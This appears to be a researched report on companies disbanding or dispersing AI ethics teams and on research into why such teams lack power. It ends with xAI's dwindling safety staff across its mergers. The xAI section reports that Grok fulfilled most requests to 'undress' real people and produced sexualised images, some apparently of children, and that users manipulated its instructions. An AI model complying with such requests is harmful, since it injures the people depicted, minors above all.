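| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Unclear | Dispersal | More resources for generative AI | Staff inside the generative AI and infrastructure groups |
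| Google, Responsible Innovation | January 2024 | About 30 | Relocation of 90% of the staff | Closer links with existing product reviews | Trust and safety |

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and the Ethics and Society team helped product teams follow them. The team was largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. One former member said that people often read the office's principles and had no idea how they applied. The team showed people how to apply them and wrote rules where there were none. It also designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helped designers imagine the harms a product might cause.

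In 2022 the team was studying the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products. One memo dealt with Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. In tests, prompts with just an artist's name and a word such as "painting" produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned that this could damage artists' livelihoods and Microsoft's reputation. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the name.

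Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither proposal before launching the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts may be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes, but the team's two proposals would have restricted the product most visibly.

*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report republished by Communications Today, describes documents from about May 2022 in which ethicists and other employees also warned that a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking.

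In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of its AI ethics team to other parts of the company, leaving about seven people on it. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained why in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing hard to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company could do to society. Montgomery refused, but said the team was "evolving" and would not go away.

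The remaining members joined daily meetings with the people building Bing's chatbot. In December, Montgomery wrote to them that their work was still vital. After Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023, they recorded further worries that users would depend on it too much, believe its mistakes or take it for a person. On 6 March, they joined a video call with Montgomery and learned that Microsoft was closing the team after all. Some reports date the closure to January, when Microsoft announced 10,000 layoffs that included the team's.

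Microsoft responded that fewer than ten people had lost their jobs and that hundreds still worked on responsible AI. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, quotes a spokesperson who said that over six years the company had added people to product teams to make sure the teams followed its AI principles, and had enlarged the Office of Responsible AI, which reviewed sensitive uses and argued for policies to protect customers. Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft that still worked on the subject.

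These groups existed, but their influence is harder to establish. Five current and former employees told the Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce the office's rules. Ethics specialists working on the chatbot also could not find out what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems, although transparency was one of Microsoft's principles. Natasha Crampton, who ran the office, replied that key people did have access to the data. Even if she was right, hundreds of people could work on responsible AI without any of them taking over the team's job of turning general principles into design decisions.

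### Google's researchers and reviewers

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. It warned, among other things, that such models could produce abusive or discriminatory language. Google executives told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more open. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was stable.

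In December Google announced that it had accepted Gebru's resignation, while she said it had fired her by e-mail. Both accounts drew on her conditional offer to leave, but she had not chosen to go that week. Google locked Mitchell out of its network in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, after accusing her of saving work e-mails to a personal account. Fortune (2021) reports that the company then put its ethics researchers and several fairness teams under one executive, Marian Croak, to ease tensions after months of conflict.

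Croak promised to double the size of the ethics team. But Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, resigned that April (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*). A year after the promise, Tech Brew (2022) found Google unwilling to give many details of its progress. One member of the division said they had to convince product teams that ethics made a product better, and that when they failed, the product went ahead without them.

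A different group, Responsible Innovation, checked Google's projects against the AI principles the company had adopted in 2018 after employees protested against a military contract. Its head, Jen Gennai, had helped to write the principles. Dave (2024) reports in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that the group stopped the release of image and voice generators that people could have used to make deepfakes. One of its reviews also led Google to limit how its chatbot, Bard, used personal pronouns, so that users would be less likely to treat it as human. However, most teams did not have to ask for the group's review, whereas every project had to pass a privacy review.

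That influence weakened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, describes a meeting that December where Gennai told her group that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on their readiness for release, and she suggested that 80% or 85% might now be enough for fairness, though child safety would still need 100%.

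In March 2023 two of Gennai's reviewers recommended that Google not launch Bard yet. According to people familiar with the process, Gennai took out the recommendation and played down the risks. She says she added risks to the document and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited release. She also says reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead. If so, Google had denied its reviewers a say in the most important release of the year. The group still had its staff, name and procedures at this point, and it carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023.

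Google split the group in January 2024. It moved 90% of the roughly 30 members to trust and safety, left the rest where they were and apparently laid off nobody. Gennai left her post the same month. A spokesperson said the move would strengthen the work by placing the team at the centre of established product reviews, but would not say how Google would now check projects against its principles. A council at Google DeepMind had already taken over the ethical reviews of Google's most advanced models. In April 2024 Google moved its responsible AI researchers to DeepMind too, which would put them "closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*.

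### Meta and Twitch

Meta set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to look for possible harms in new products and in changes to old ones. For example, PC Gamer reports that the team advised Facebook's dating service not to let users filter people by race. Meta closed the team in September 2022, two months after reporting its first fall in revenue since it went public. Taylor (2022) reports in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that the company's shares had lost more than half their value that year. GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team* reports that Meta explained the closure by saying it was better to assign teams to specific issues than to keep one central team.

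Meta also had a Responsible AI team, which worked on privacy, fairness and transparency. Meta (2023) wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team" in its response to the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit, held at the start of November 2023. It broke up the team that same month. Verdict reports that most members moved to the group building generative AI products and the others to AI infrastructure, and Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI across the company.

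The statement to the summit may have been accurate when Meta made it, but it offered only weeks of assurance. The new arrangement did not last long either. In May 2025 Meta split its generative AI organisation into smaller teams to speed up product development, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Specialists who join a product group have to move again whenever the company reorganises it.

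Twitch created the youngest of these teams in 2022 to look for discrimination in the algorithms that recommend streamers. It asked streamers to fill in demographic surveys so it could measure the problem. In March 2023, days after a new chief executive took over, Twitch dismissed the team along with about 400 of its 2,500 employees. According to a Washington Post report republished by Prasashan, Twitch also moved people who had worked part-time on the subject to other topics.

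Twitch then made every team that worked on AI products accountable for bias, according to a Financial Times report reproduced in Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*. These teams were in principle best placed to fix bias, but they took on the duty just after Twitch had dismissed or reassigned the employees who knew how to detect it.

### Why the companies made the cuts

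General layoffs explain some of the timing. Rumman Chowdhury told the Post that companies see ethics work as a cost. When very few people at a company do this work, even a small cut can end it. In the summer of 2022, Snap laid off one of its only full-time specialists in machine-learning fairness, which a former employee said derailed a new working group on the subject.

But layoffs do not explain why companies closed whole teams. Twitch dismissed 16% of its staff and about 15% of the people who monitored abuse, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023), yet it dismissed the entire ethics team. Microsoft also closed its whole team while laying off 10,000 people, about 5% of its workforce, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*. The savings were small. If each of Microsoft's last seven ethics specialists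 cost $500,000 a year, closing the team saved $3.5 million a year, and Microsoft had by then invested $11 billion in OpenAI. Managers who must cut a set number of jobs may find it easier to close a small unit than to take one person from each of seven others, but they still have to decide which unit they can do without.

Higher interest rates are a more general version of the same explanation. The US central bank raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5% a year later. A benefit of $1 million in ten years is worth about $905,000 today at an interest rate of 1%, but only $614,000 at 5%. Rising rates therefore reduce the present value of work that prevents distant harms, but they do the same to other long-term projects, including AI research, on which Microsoft and Google were spending more. Rates may have forced companies to choose between projects, but they do not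 explain why companies cut ethics teams. Nor can rising rates explain Gebru's departure, which happened when rates were near zero.

The race to release chatbots best explains Microsoft's decision, because Montgomery gave it as the reason in a recorded meeting. That meeting took place before ChatGPT came out, so the pressure came first from Microsoft's own plans for OpenAI's models, then grew with the public's enthusiasm after the release. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, wrote in an e-mail that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later.

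Google's handling of two similar products shows the effect of competition. In 2020 it judged a chatbot called Meena too risky to release, according to three people who knew of the process. In 2023 it released Bard over its reviewers' objections. Bard had more safeguards and Google called it an experiment, but the owner was the same and the main change was that a rival had a popular chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its checks for harm, and that employees at Meta were sharing memos calling for faster approval. Competition could also explain Meta's decision to move its responsible AI staff into generative AI. It does not explain the Twitch case well, since Twitch was not trying to sell a chatbot, and it explains at most a small part of Meta's 2022 closure, which came before ChatGPT.

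Conflict over findings is clearest in the case of Gebru and Mitchell. Microsoft's team had criticised Bing Image Creator in a memo in the months before its break-up, but its members said they generally tried to support product development, and no published evidence connects the memo with the closure. No such dispute has been reported behind the cuts at Meta or Twitch, though one could have gone unreported because staff who fear for their jobs may keep objections to themselves. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, called the period after Gebru's departure "a scary time". She pointed out that ethics staff were hired to say when a product was not ready, which slows its release.

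The companies said that specialists could do more good inside product teams. This explanation fits October 2022, when Microsoft transferred most of its ethics team. It fits March 2023 much less well, because the people Microsoft dismissed then were already attending the Bing team's daily meetings, and so were working about as closely with a product as a central team can. Some later found work in Microsoft's other responsible AI groups.

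Across the six cases, competition and cost pressure together explain most of the cuts after 2021, while a dispute over research explains Google's cuts in 2020 and 2021. These pressures can arise without a change of ownership.

### What was different about Twitter

Twitter closed its ethics team in November 2022, two months after Meta closed its own and four months before Microsoft and Twitch did the same. Twitter was losing money and, like much of the industry, cutting costs. The timing and motive therefore look ordinary, despite Twitter's famous new owner.

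The speed of Twitter's cuts was less ordinary. Microsoft closed its team about five months after breaking it up, and most members took their knowledge and contacts to other jobs inside the company. Twitter's new management took a week to dismiss all but one member of a team that had 18 people, according to the Post. Microsoft, Meta and Google could also name groups that would continue at least part of the work, while Twitter named none.

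Twitch makes it harder to explain the closures by a change of owner alone. It had had the same owner since 2014 when it dismissed its whole ethics team in a single round of layoffs, and it created no successor unit. If Twitter had laid off half its employees at random, a team of 18 would have had about one chance in 14,000 of keeping one member or none. If Twitch had laid off 16% of its employees at random, a team of five would have had about one chance in 10,000 of losing everyone. By this rough measure, Twitch singled out its ethics team about as sharply as Twitter did.

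A company can therefore close an ethics team completely without a change of owner. At Twitter, the sale probably removed the middle stage that Microsoft's and Meta's staff went through. Montgomery had worked with the Ethics and Society team, had to face its members in a meeting and had other departments that could take them. Musk's managers had arrived days earlier and were dismissing half the company, so they had few places to send anyone and little time to find out what the team knew. The contrast is strongest for continuity and weaker for influence, because Google's reviewers lost much of their influence without losing their jobs.

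### Can dispersal improve the work?

The case for spreading ethics specialists across product teams is stronger than its timing suggests. A specialist who works with engineers every day can object to a design before they build it, when it is still easy to change. Chowdhury, who had every reason to defend central teams, told the Post that closer integration could have advantages if companies such as Microsoft and Meta were serious about it. Google's decision to move researchers closer to the people who build its models rests on the same argument.

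But dispersed specialists still depend on product managers. One former Google employee who asked to work on fairness said managers routinely discouraged it as a distraction from "real work", and that it affected their performance review. A central team can protect such a person by setting their goals and judging their work. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that when she visited Microsoft several years earlier, it had spread ethical principles across the company. But she thought this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre.

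If Bryson is right, specialists in product teams and a central group probably need each other, so Microsoft's growth in one was a poor reason to close the other. This is only a prediction, but Microsoft could have tested it. When the company dispersed the team in October 2022, some product groups presumably received specialists and others did not. An outside tester could have run the same checks on products from both kinds of group, before and after the move. The number of problems each group found for itself would be a poor measure, because a group with a good specialist may find more of them.

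Microsoft and Meta defended their decisions with headcounts and assurances, which cannot show whether the ethics work survived or improved after the staff moved to other teams. Better measures would be how many serious problems reached users, how long the company took to correct them, and how often a specialist's finding changed or delayed a launch. The company would also have to record how much time the transferred staff still spent on ethics a year later. If most had become ordinary designers and engineers, the move would have gradually eliminated the ethics work, but if they had kept doing it and won more changes than the central team had, the companies would have been right to move them.

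## What research says about why ethics teams are weak and what takeovers do to safety

Companies have closed ethics teams both with and without a change of owner, so how they set the teams up is probably part of the explanation. Ethics staff at many companies described similar weaknesses to researchers who interviewed them between 2019 and 2023. But the researchers did not follow any team through a sale, and the best evidence on how new owners affect safety comes from other industries.

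### Responsibility without authority

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people, from 19 organisations, whose work included making AI fairer or more accountable. The interviews took place in late 2019. More than half of the interviewees worked on this alone. Eleven did it on top of their official jobs, and some of these volunteers did not know how to present it in their performance reviews. In several cases, the company created a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in models about to go into use.

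Most interviewees described companies that acted only under pressure from the press or regulators. Some made use of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, heard about a problem. Several senior interviewees said managers listened to them because of their rank. A data scientist who volunteered with one company's team had seen ethical problems, but said more senior people made the decisions and did not welcome scrutiny.

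The researchers took these findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company with the same problems. Several groups proposed giving individual employees, oversight committees and outside board members the power to stop an AI system without being overruled.

Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the study with three others, had moved to Twitter by the time it came out. She knew the case for a veto well, but her team at Twitter apparently didn't have one.

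For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars. The interviewees generally found colleagues friendly and willing to help, but they could not require anyone to change a product, so they had to persuade people one at a time. The researchers call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for their work, much as a founder does for a new company.

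One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she had come to help them make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team before deciding whom to invite to his presentation of results. A third said that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

In 2023 Ahlawat and colleagues heard similar accounts, even at companies with formal review procedures. Their interviewees were most successful when they could argue that a change was required by law, would improve the product or would end a public scandal. A single lawyer could override executives' objections by saying that a regulation applied. One product manager said that when there was no legal risk and fairness would make the product worse in some way, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road".

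The researchers call what they found "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product worth releasing. They mean ethics work limited mostly to what a company does under pressure from regulators, customers or bad publicity. Much of an ethics team's influence therefore depends on this outside pressure and shrinks when the pressure eases.

### Targets, budgets and burnout

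Product teams work towards numerical targets such as clicks, new users or revenue. Ethics work is often useful because it prevents harm, and it is hard to count harms that didn't happen. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said a lack of suitable measures was one of their biggest problems, and that they were usually judged on work that brought in revenue.

Ali and colleagues interviewed an intern who had worked at a company that made its money by keeping users' attention. His team wanted to make the company's AI products more responsible by slowing some things down, but it first had to show convincingly that the company would lose more money without the change than with it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The company's product teams probably could not have met that standard for most of their own ideas.

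In their 2026 review of 161 studies, Deng and colleagues report that more than 120 mention companies giving responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. The review describes understaffed teams with insecure jobs, and deadlines so short that staff could check for bias only superficially. Some teams wanted outside experts to help test their models but could not afford them. Start-ups generally had more trouble than large companies.

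These shortages also wear people out. According to the review, many studies attribute burnout to a lack of staff, because those who remain take on work outside their own jobs. Some people Rakova and colleagues interviewed described stress, and some had left their organisations within about a year. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had started the ethics work at his company and then quit. He expected to be the one to notice a serious problem around a launch and have to blow the whistle, and he had no protection if he did.

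The count of 120 studies shows how often researchers hear this complaint, but not how serious the problem is at a typical company. The review also includes the study by Rakova and colleagues, so it agrees with them partly because it counts their findings. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and *Walking the Walk* has four authors, one of whom worked at Google. Working for these companies might have made the researchers more cautious, but their findings don't make either company look good.

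The review also found progress at some companies, which have created specialised jobs, introduced regular tests and begun to count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, when they thought AI ethics was being taken more seriously. Yet Microsoft, Twitch and Meta all closed teams in 2023. Companies may have accepted that AI ethics matters but doubted that they needed a separate team for it.

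### Decoupling

Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's formal structures and its day-to-day practice "decoupling". The idea goes back to a 1977 article in which John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt some structures because outsiders expect them, then carry on much as before. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school whose head announces a new teaching policy but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

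Their best example from industry is a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva. Nearly everything he managed relied on automation, but he told the interviewer he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team. He explained that each product team had its own standards and that a small team could not keep auditing every product. He had never noticed an ethical problem around a launch, and said such problems were rare because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

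Siva's company could truthfully tell the public that it had a fairness team, even though the team had no part in his launches. Nobody had to act in bad faith for this to happen. He was probably right that a few people could not audit everything, and he had no reason to ask for an audit that might delay his work.

Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to estimate awareness across the industry, but product managers are the people an ethics team most needs to reach.

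A company can also follow a policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. Engineers whose testing platform includes a fairness measure may check the score every time and still approve the change regardless of the result. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend that companies count how often a change fails the fairness test and goes ahead anyway. That count would show the gap between following the policy and achieving its purpose, which a list of the company's tools and procedures cannot.

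Decoupling makes it harder to judge a takeover. If a buyer closes a team whose advice nobody used, the public loses less than it would appear from the headlines. A buyer can also keep such a team at little cost and point to it as proof of good intentions. Microsoft's team was different because its members worked closely with the people building Bing's chatbot.

### When managers change

Ethics staff who lack formal power rely on people who choose to help them. For the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, settling an ethical dispute often depended on whom they knew and trusted in the company. At several companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, particular executives had paid for more staff and new datasets. Some also sided with the ethics team in arguments with product managers.

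This support is easy to lose. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that such teams existed on "the whims of people in power" and that their work could disappear overnight. Several people lost their jobs shortly before or after taking part in the study. At one company, a senior ethics employee was laid off and a colleague was informally asked to continue some of the work as a volunteer. That company had returned to the volunteer arrangement that Rakova and colleagues often found in 2019.

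Reorganisations do similar damage even when nobody is dismissed. An intern Ali and colleagues interviewed had three bosses in three months. He could not find out what earlier staff had learned, so he risked repeating projects that others had already tried. The researchers point out that frequent reorganisations also break up the relationships ethics staff rely on to get things done.

A takeover resembles a reorganisation that starts at the top, so it probably has the same effects on a larger scale, though none of these researchers examined a sale. The executive who protected the team may leave, and that person's support, like the implicit promises that other employees rely on, does not bind a successor. Product managers who used to help out of goodwill will look to their new bosses for priorities. An ethics team that heard about launches through friendly conversations may stop hearing about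 them and lose its influence before anyone decides what to do with the team.

Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that backing from senior managers matters more for procedures, such as a compulsory review before release, than for technical tools, which an ethics team can often arrange directly with a product team. If the same is true after a sale, shared tools should last longer than compulsory reviews.

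New managers could also help. If a hostile executive had blocked a team's work for years, the team would benefit when that executive left. A buyer with strict review procedures might also extend them to the company it bought. The interviews contain little evidence either way.

### Injuries and deaths after buyouts

Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and large loans, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within several years. They have bought so many that researchers can compare large numbers of companies that were sold with similar ones that were not, which nobody can yet do for AI ethics teams.

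*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) used US government injury records to compare workplaces of publicly traded companies bought by private equity firms with similar workplaces that had not gone through a buyout. After the buyouts, the injury rate fell by roughly 11% to 15% of its earlier level relative to the comparison group, and the improvement lasted.

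Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, found the opposite in American nursing homes. They studied patients covered by Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Comparing raw death rates would have been misleading, because homes owned by private equity firms admitted healthier patients.

The researchers solved this problem by using distance. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, so two similar patients may end up under different kinds of owner only because of their addresses. Among patients whose choice depended on distance, going to a home owned by a private equity firm raised the short-term risk of death by about 11%, or about 111 deaths for every 100 that would have occurred in other homes. After the buyouts, the homes also employed fewer nurses and complied less well with care standards, which helps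 explain the additional deaths.

A change of owner can therefore make people safer or less safe. Three differences between the industries may explain why, and they also suggest which industries AI products most resemble.

| | Workplace injuries | Deaths in nursing homes | Harm from a biased AI product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers? | Employees, who can complain or leave | Frail patients, who cannot easily judge their care or move | Users and other people, who may never know |
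| Who bears the cost? | Partly the employer, through insurance and lost work | Mostly patients and their families | Mostly the people harmed, unless there is a lawsuit or scandal |
| Who measures it? | The employer, because the law requires records | The government records deaths, but linking them to an owner takes research | Often only the company's own ethics team |

An owner who wants to cut costs has a reason to prevent injuries that the company will pay for, but much less reason to employ another nurse if the nursing home's income would stay the same without one. AI bias looks more like the nursing home case, in that other people suffer the harm and the company doesn't pay for it. Measurement is a bigger problem for AI, though. Medicare continued to record deaths whoever owned the nursing home, whereas a buyer that closes an AI ethics team may also end the only measurement of the harm.

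This explanation is plausible, but two studies of such different industries cannot confirm it. The companies in the injury study had all been publicly traded, so their managers may have neglected safety to meet short-term profit targets, and a private owner may have relieved that pressure. Also, most buyers of AI companies are not private equity firms. A large technology company that buys a start-up may plan to keep it permanently, and a scandal at the start-up could damage the buyer's other products.

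The comparison still gives a more useful prediction than that takeovers are bad for safety in general. New owners should be more likely to keep safety work whose failure would quickly cost them money. Twitter fits this fairly well, since it kept a much larger share of its trust and safety staff than of its ethics team.

### The cases that nobody reports

The known cases are a poor sample of what happens to ethics teams after a sale, because journalists seldom cover teams that survive and cover closures most when the buyer is famous.

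Uneven press coverage can make closures look much more common than they are. Suppose 50 companies with ethics teams change hands and ten of the new owners close the team, a true closure rate of 20%. If journalists report eight of the ten closures but only two of the 40 survivals, 80% of the published cases will be closures. Even the true rate would not show whether a sale makes closure more likely unless it were compared with the rate at similar companies that were not sold.

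Interviews also have a selection problem. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers had advised them about confidential information. Angry former employees may be more willing to talk than contented ones, which would make companies look worse than they are. But the people with the most damaging stories may be under the strictest agreements, so it is hard to say which way the results are biased.

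Much of the reporting on individual companies relies on current and former employees, many of whom are unnamed because they have good reason to fear for their jobs. They are usually the only people willing to describe a team from the inside. But they rarely see the discussions where executives decide to close a team, and people who have just lost their jobs may mistake a budget cut for a judgement on their work. The recording of Microsoft's October 2022 meeting is valuable because it preserves a manager's own explanation.

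Ethics work can also begin or grow under a new owner, as it did at Twitch and DeepMind. Twitch set up its responsible AI team in 2022, eight years after Amazon bought the company, although the team lasted only about a year. DeepMind was a small start-up when Google bought it in 2014, and by 2026 it had a responsibility team of about 90 people. It must have created most of those jobs with Google's money. Google then decided to move the team into its policy department, but Google's ownership had allowed the work to expand for much of the time since the sale.

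Neither Twitch nor DeepMind shows that an existing ethics team can keep its staff and influence after a sale. Twitch created its team long after it was sold, and DeepMind in 2014 had only an agreement about a future ethics board. A well-documented case of an established team that did keep both under a new owner would be more informative than another account of a closure, but none has received as much attention as the closures.

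Researchers could fill this gap without access to company secrets. They could list every company with ethics staff that was sold, match each with a similar company that was not, and use public career profiles to follow the ethics staff at both for two or three years. The comparison would show whether sales make closures more likely, but not whether the surviving teams kept their influence.

Researchers know least about the leading AI companies. Most of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed concern older kinds of AI that sort or predict, and they say it is unclear how far the findings apply to companies that build large generative models. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, preferably by people who stay long enough to see the work change.

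## xAI's safety staff through two mergers, 2025 and 2026

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the chatbot Grok, went through two mergers in less than a year. Shortly before the second, users made a flood of sexualised images with Grok, and soon after it former employees told reporters that xAI had almost no safety work left. The mergers look like an obvious cause. But Musk controlled all the companies before and after both deals, and most of the known complaints date from before the second one.

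### Two mergers under the same control

xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for people thinking of buying its shares, the company describes both deals as "between entities under common control". Each merger gave the acquired company a new legal owner, but Musk could choose its managers both before and after. When he bought Twitter in 2022, by contrast, he replaced a board that had answered to other shareholders.

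SpaceX then prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed its plans confidentially on 1 April 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), published them on 20 May and scheduled its stock market listing for 12 June. The listing was to leave Musk with about 82.4% of the votes, enough to elect the whole board, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. SpaceX also said it would use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's corporate governance rules. Musk is both chief executive and chairman, so a safety team that disagreed with him would have nobody above him to appeal to.

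### A team of two or three people

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as someone building a cyberweapon with Grok. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, attributes the figure to two people and reports that OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of staff on similar teams. It gives no figure for 2024, so it is unclear whether the merger with X made the team smaller.

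A few senior employees at xAI oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour. Three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving, and none gave a reason. They were apparently Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen, whose roles as described in Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* match the Post's description. At least one online account dates their exits to February 2026, which makes them look like a result of the SpaceX merger, but the Post's date is more reliable.

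In his farewell post, Mu wrote that the safety team under him had produced xAI's first official Risk Management Framework, which sets out the dangers the company looks for in its models and how it will respond. He said the team had also written the first model cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results, and carried out several rounds of safety training on the models. This was a lot of work for such a small team, which probably had little time left to check the products that xAI's engineers were releasing.

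X had its own safety teams, which the 2022 cuts had shrunk but not eliminated. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that these teams struggled to work out whom at xAI to contact with concerns about Grok. The merger had put both groups in the same company but evidently had not given them a reliable way to work together.

### The warnings about Grok's images

In spring 2025 xAI asked the people who helped train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and other disturbing material. The company had previously told several teams to skip such material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but it had changed that rule by the summer. One person who worked on the image generator often saw users ask Grok to "undress" someone, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time.

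X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that users could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X found child abuse images largely by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, which would not include a picture that Grok had just altered.

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could alter a photo. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. California's attorney general, the United Kingdom's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026.

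Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He said Grok was meant to obey each country's laws, and that the company immediately fixed any fault users exposed by manipulating Grok's instructions. Such manipulation may have produced some of the images, but it cannot explain why, by the employee's estimate, the tool had for months fulfilled most plain requests to undress people.

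If the Post's sources are right, X's staff warned of the danger in time, but their warnings changed too little. In January, after the public outcry, X announced limits on images of real people in revealing clothing. The limits applied only in places where such images were illegal, and the Post found that users in the United States could still make them in the Grok app.

### Who said that safety was "a dead org"

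*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), a Verge article dated 13 February, quotes two anonymous former employees. One, who had left "earlier this year", said "Safety is a dead org at xAI." He said the company had let the safety team go and kept almost no safety review of its models beyond basic filters, such as those for child abuse material. He added that staff made many decisions about what to release in a group chat that included the whole company and Musk.

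The second, who had left before Musk reorganised the company that February, said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in either the image model or the chatbot, and that engineers put changes straight into the live product, for a long time without any human review. He thought Musk wanted a more "unhinged" model because Musk saw safety as a form of censorship.

Some later coverage overstated the sourcing for this claim. World Journal's *馬斯克合併xAI與SpaceX 引發離職潮 前員工曝內部2亂象*, a summary in a Chinese-language newspaper, cites several sources for the removal of the safety team, although Field cites only one. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports the two former employees' accounts separately.

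The two people may have been generalising from the parts of the company they knew, but some of what they said has other support. The Post had already reported the team's tiny size and the three senior exits. When Musk reorganised xAI that week, he named four areas, none of which was safety: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, images and video, and a project called Macrohard, meant to imitate the work of whole companies with software. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes him telling staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration".

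Each of the four product areas on the organisation chart could still include safety specialists. It is also unclear whether xAI dismissed its safety team, as the first source said, or did not replace people who resigned. The three senior employees had announced their own departures, but they could still have been under pressure to leave.

### Musk's argument against safety departments

Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job and that separate safety departments existed to reassure outsiders. He had a point about some departments. Siva, the director whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. xAI's safety team had spent part of its time on a framework and model cards, both largely for outside readers.

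But the team had also trained the models to behave more safely. If a department is only for show because it has no power, a company can give it some, such as the right to delay a release, instead of closing it and leaving the original problem unsolved.

SpaceX and Tesla, which Musk has run for many years, are a natural test of his view. Engineers throughout SpaceX do have to think about whether a rocket will fly safely, but the company has also long had a vice president responsible for build and flight reliability, and it cannot launch without a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration. Tesla employs crash-test engineers and answers to a federal car safety regulator, which investigated its Autopilot driver-assistance system for two years before Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. At both companies, specialists share safety work with ordinary engineers, and outside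 regulators check the results.

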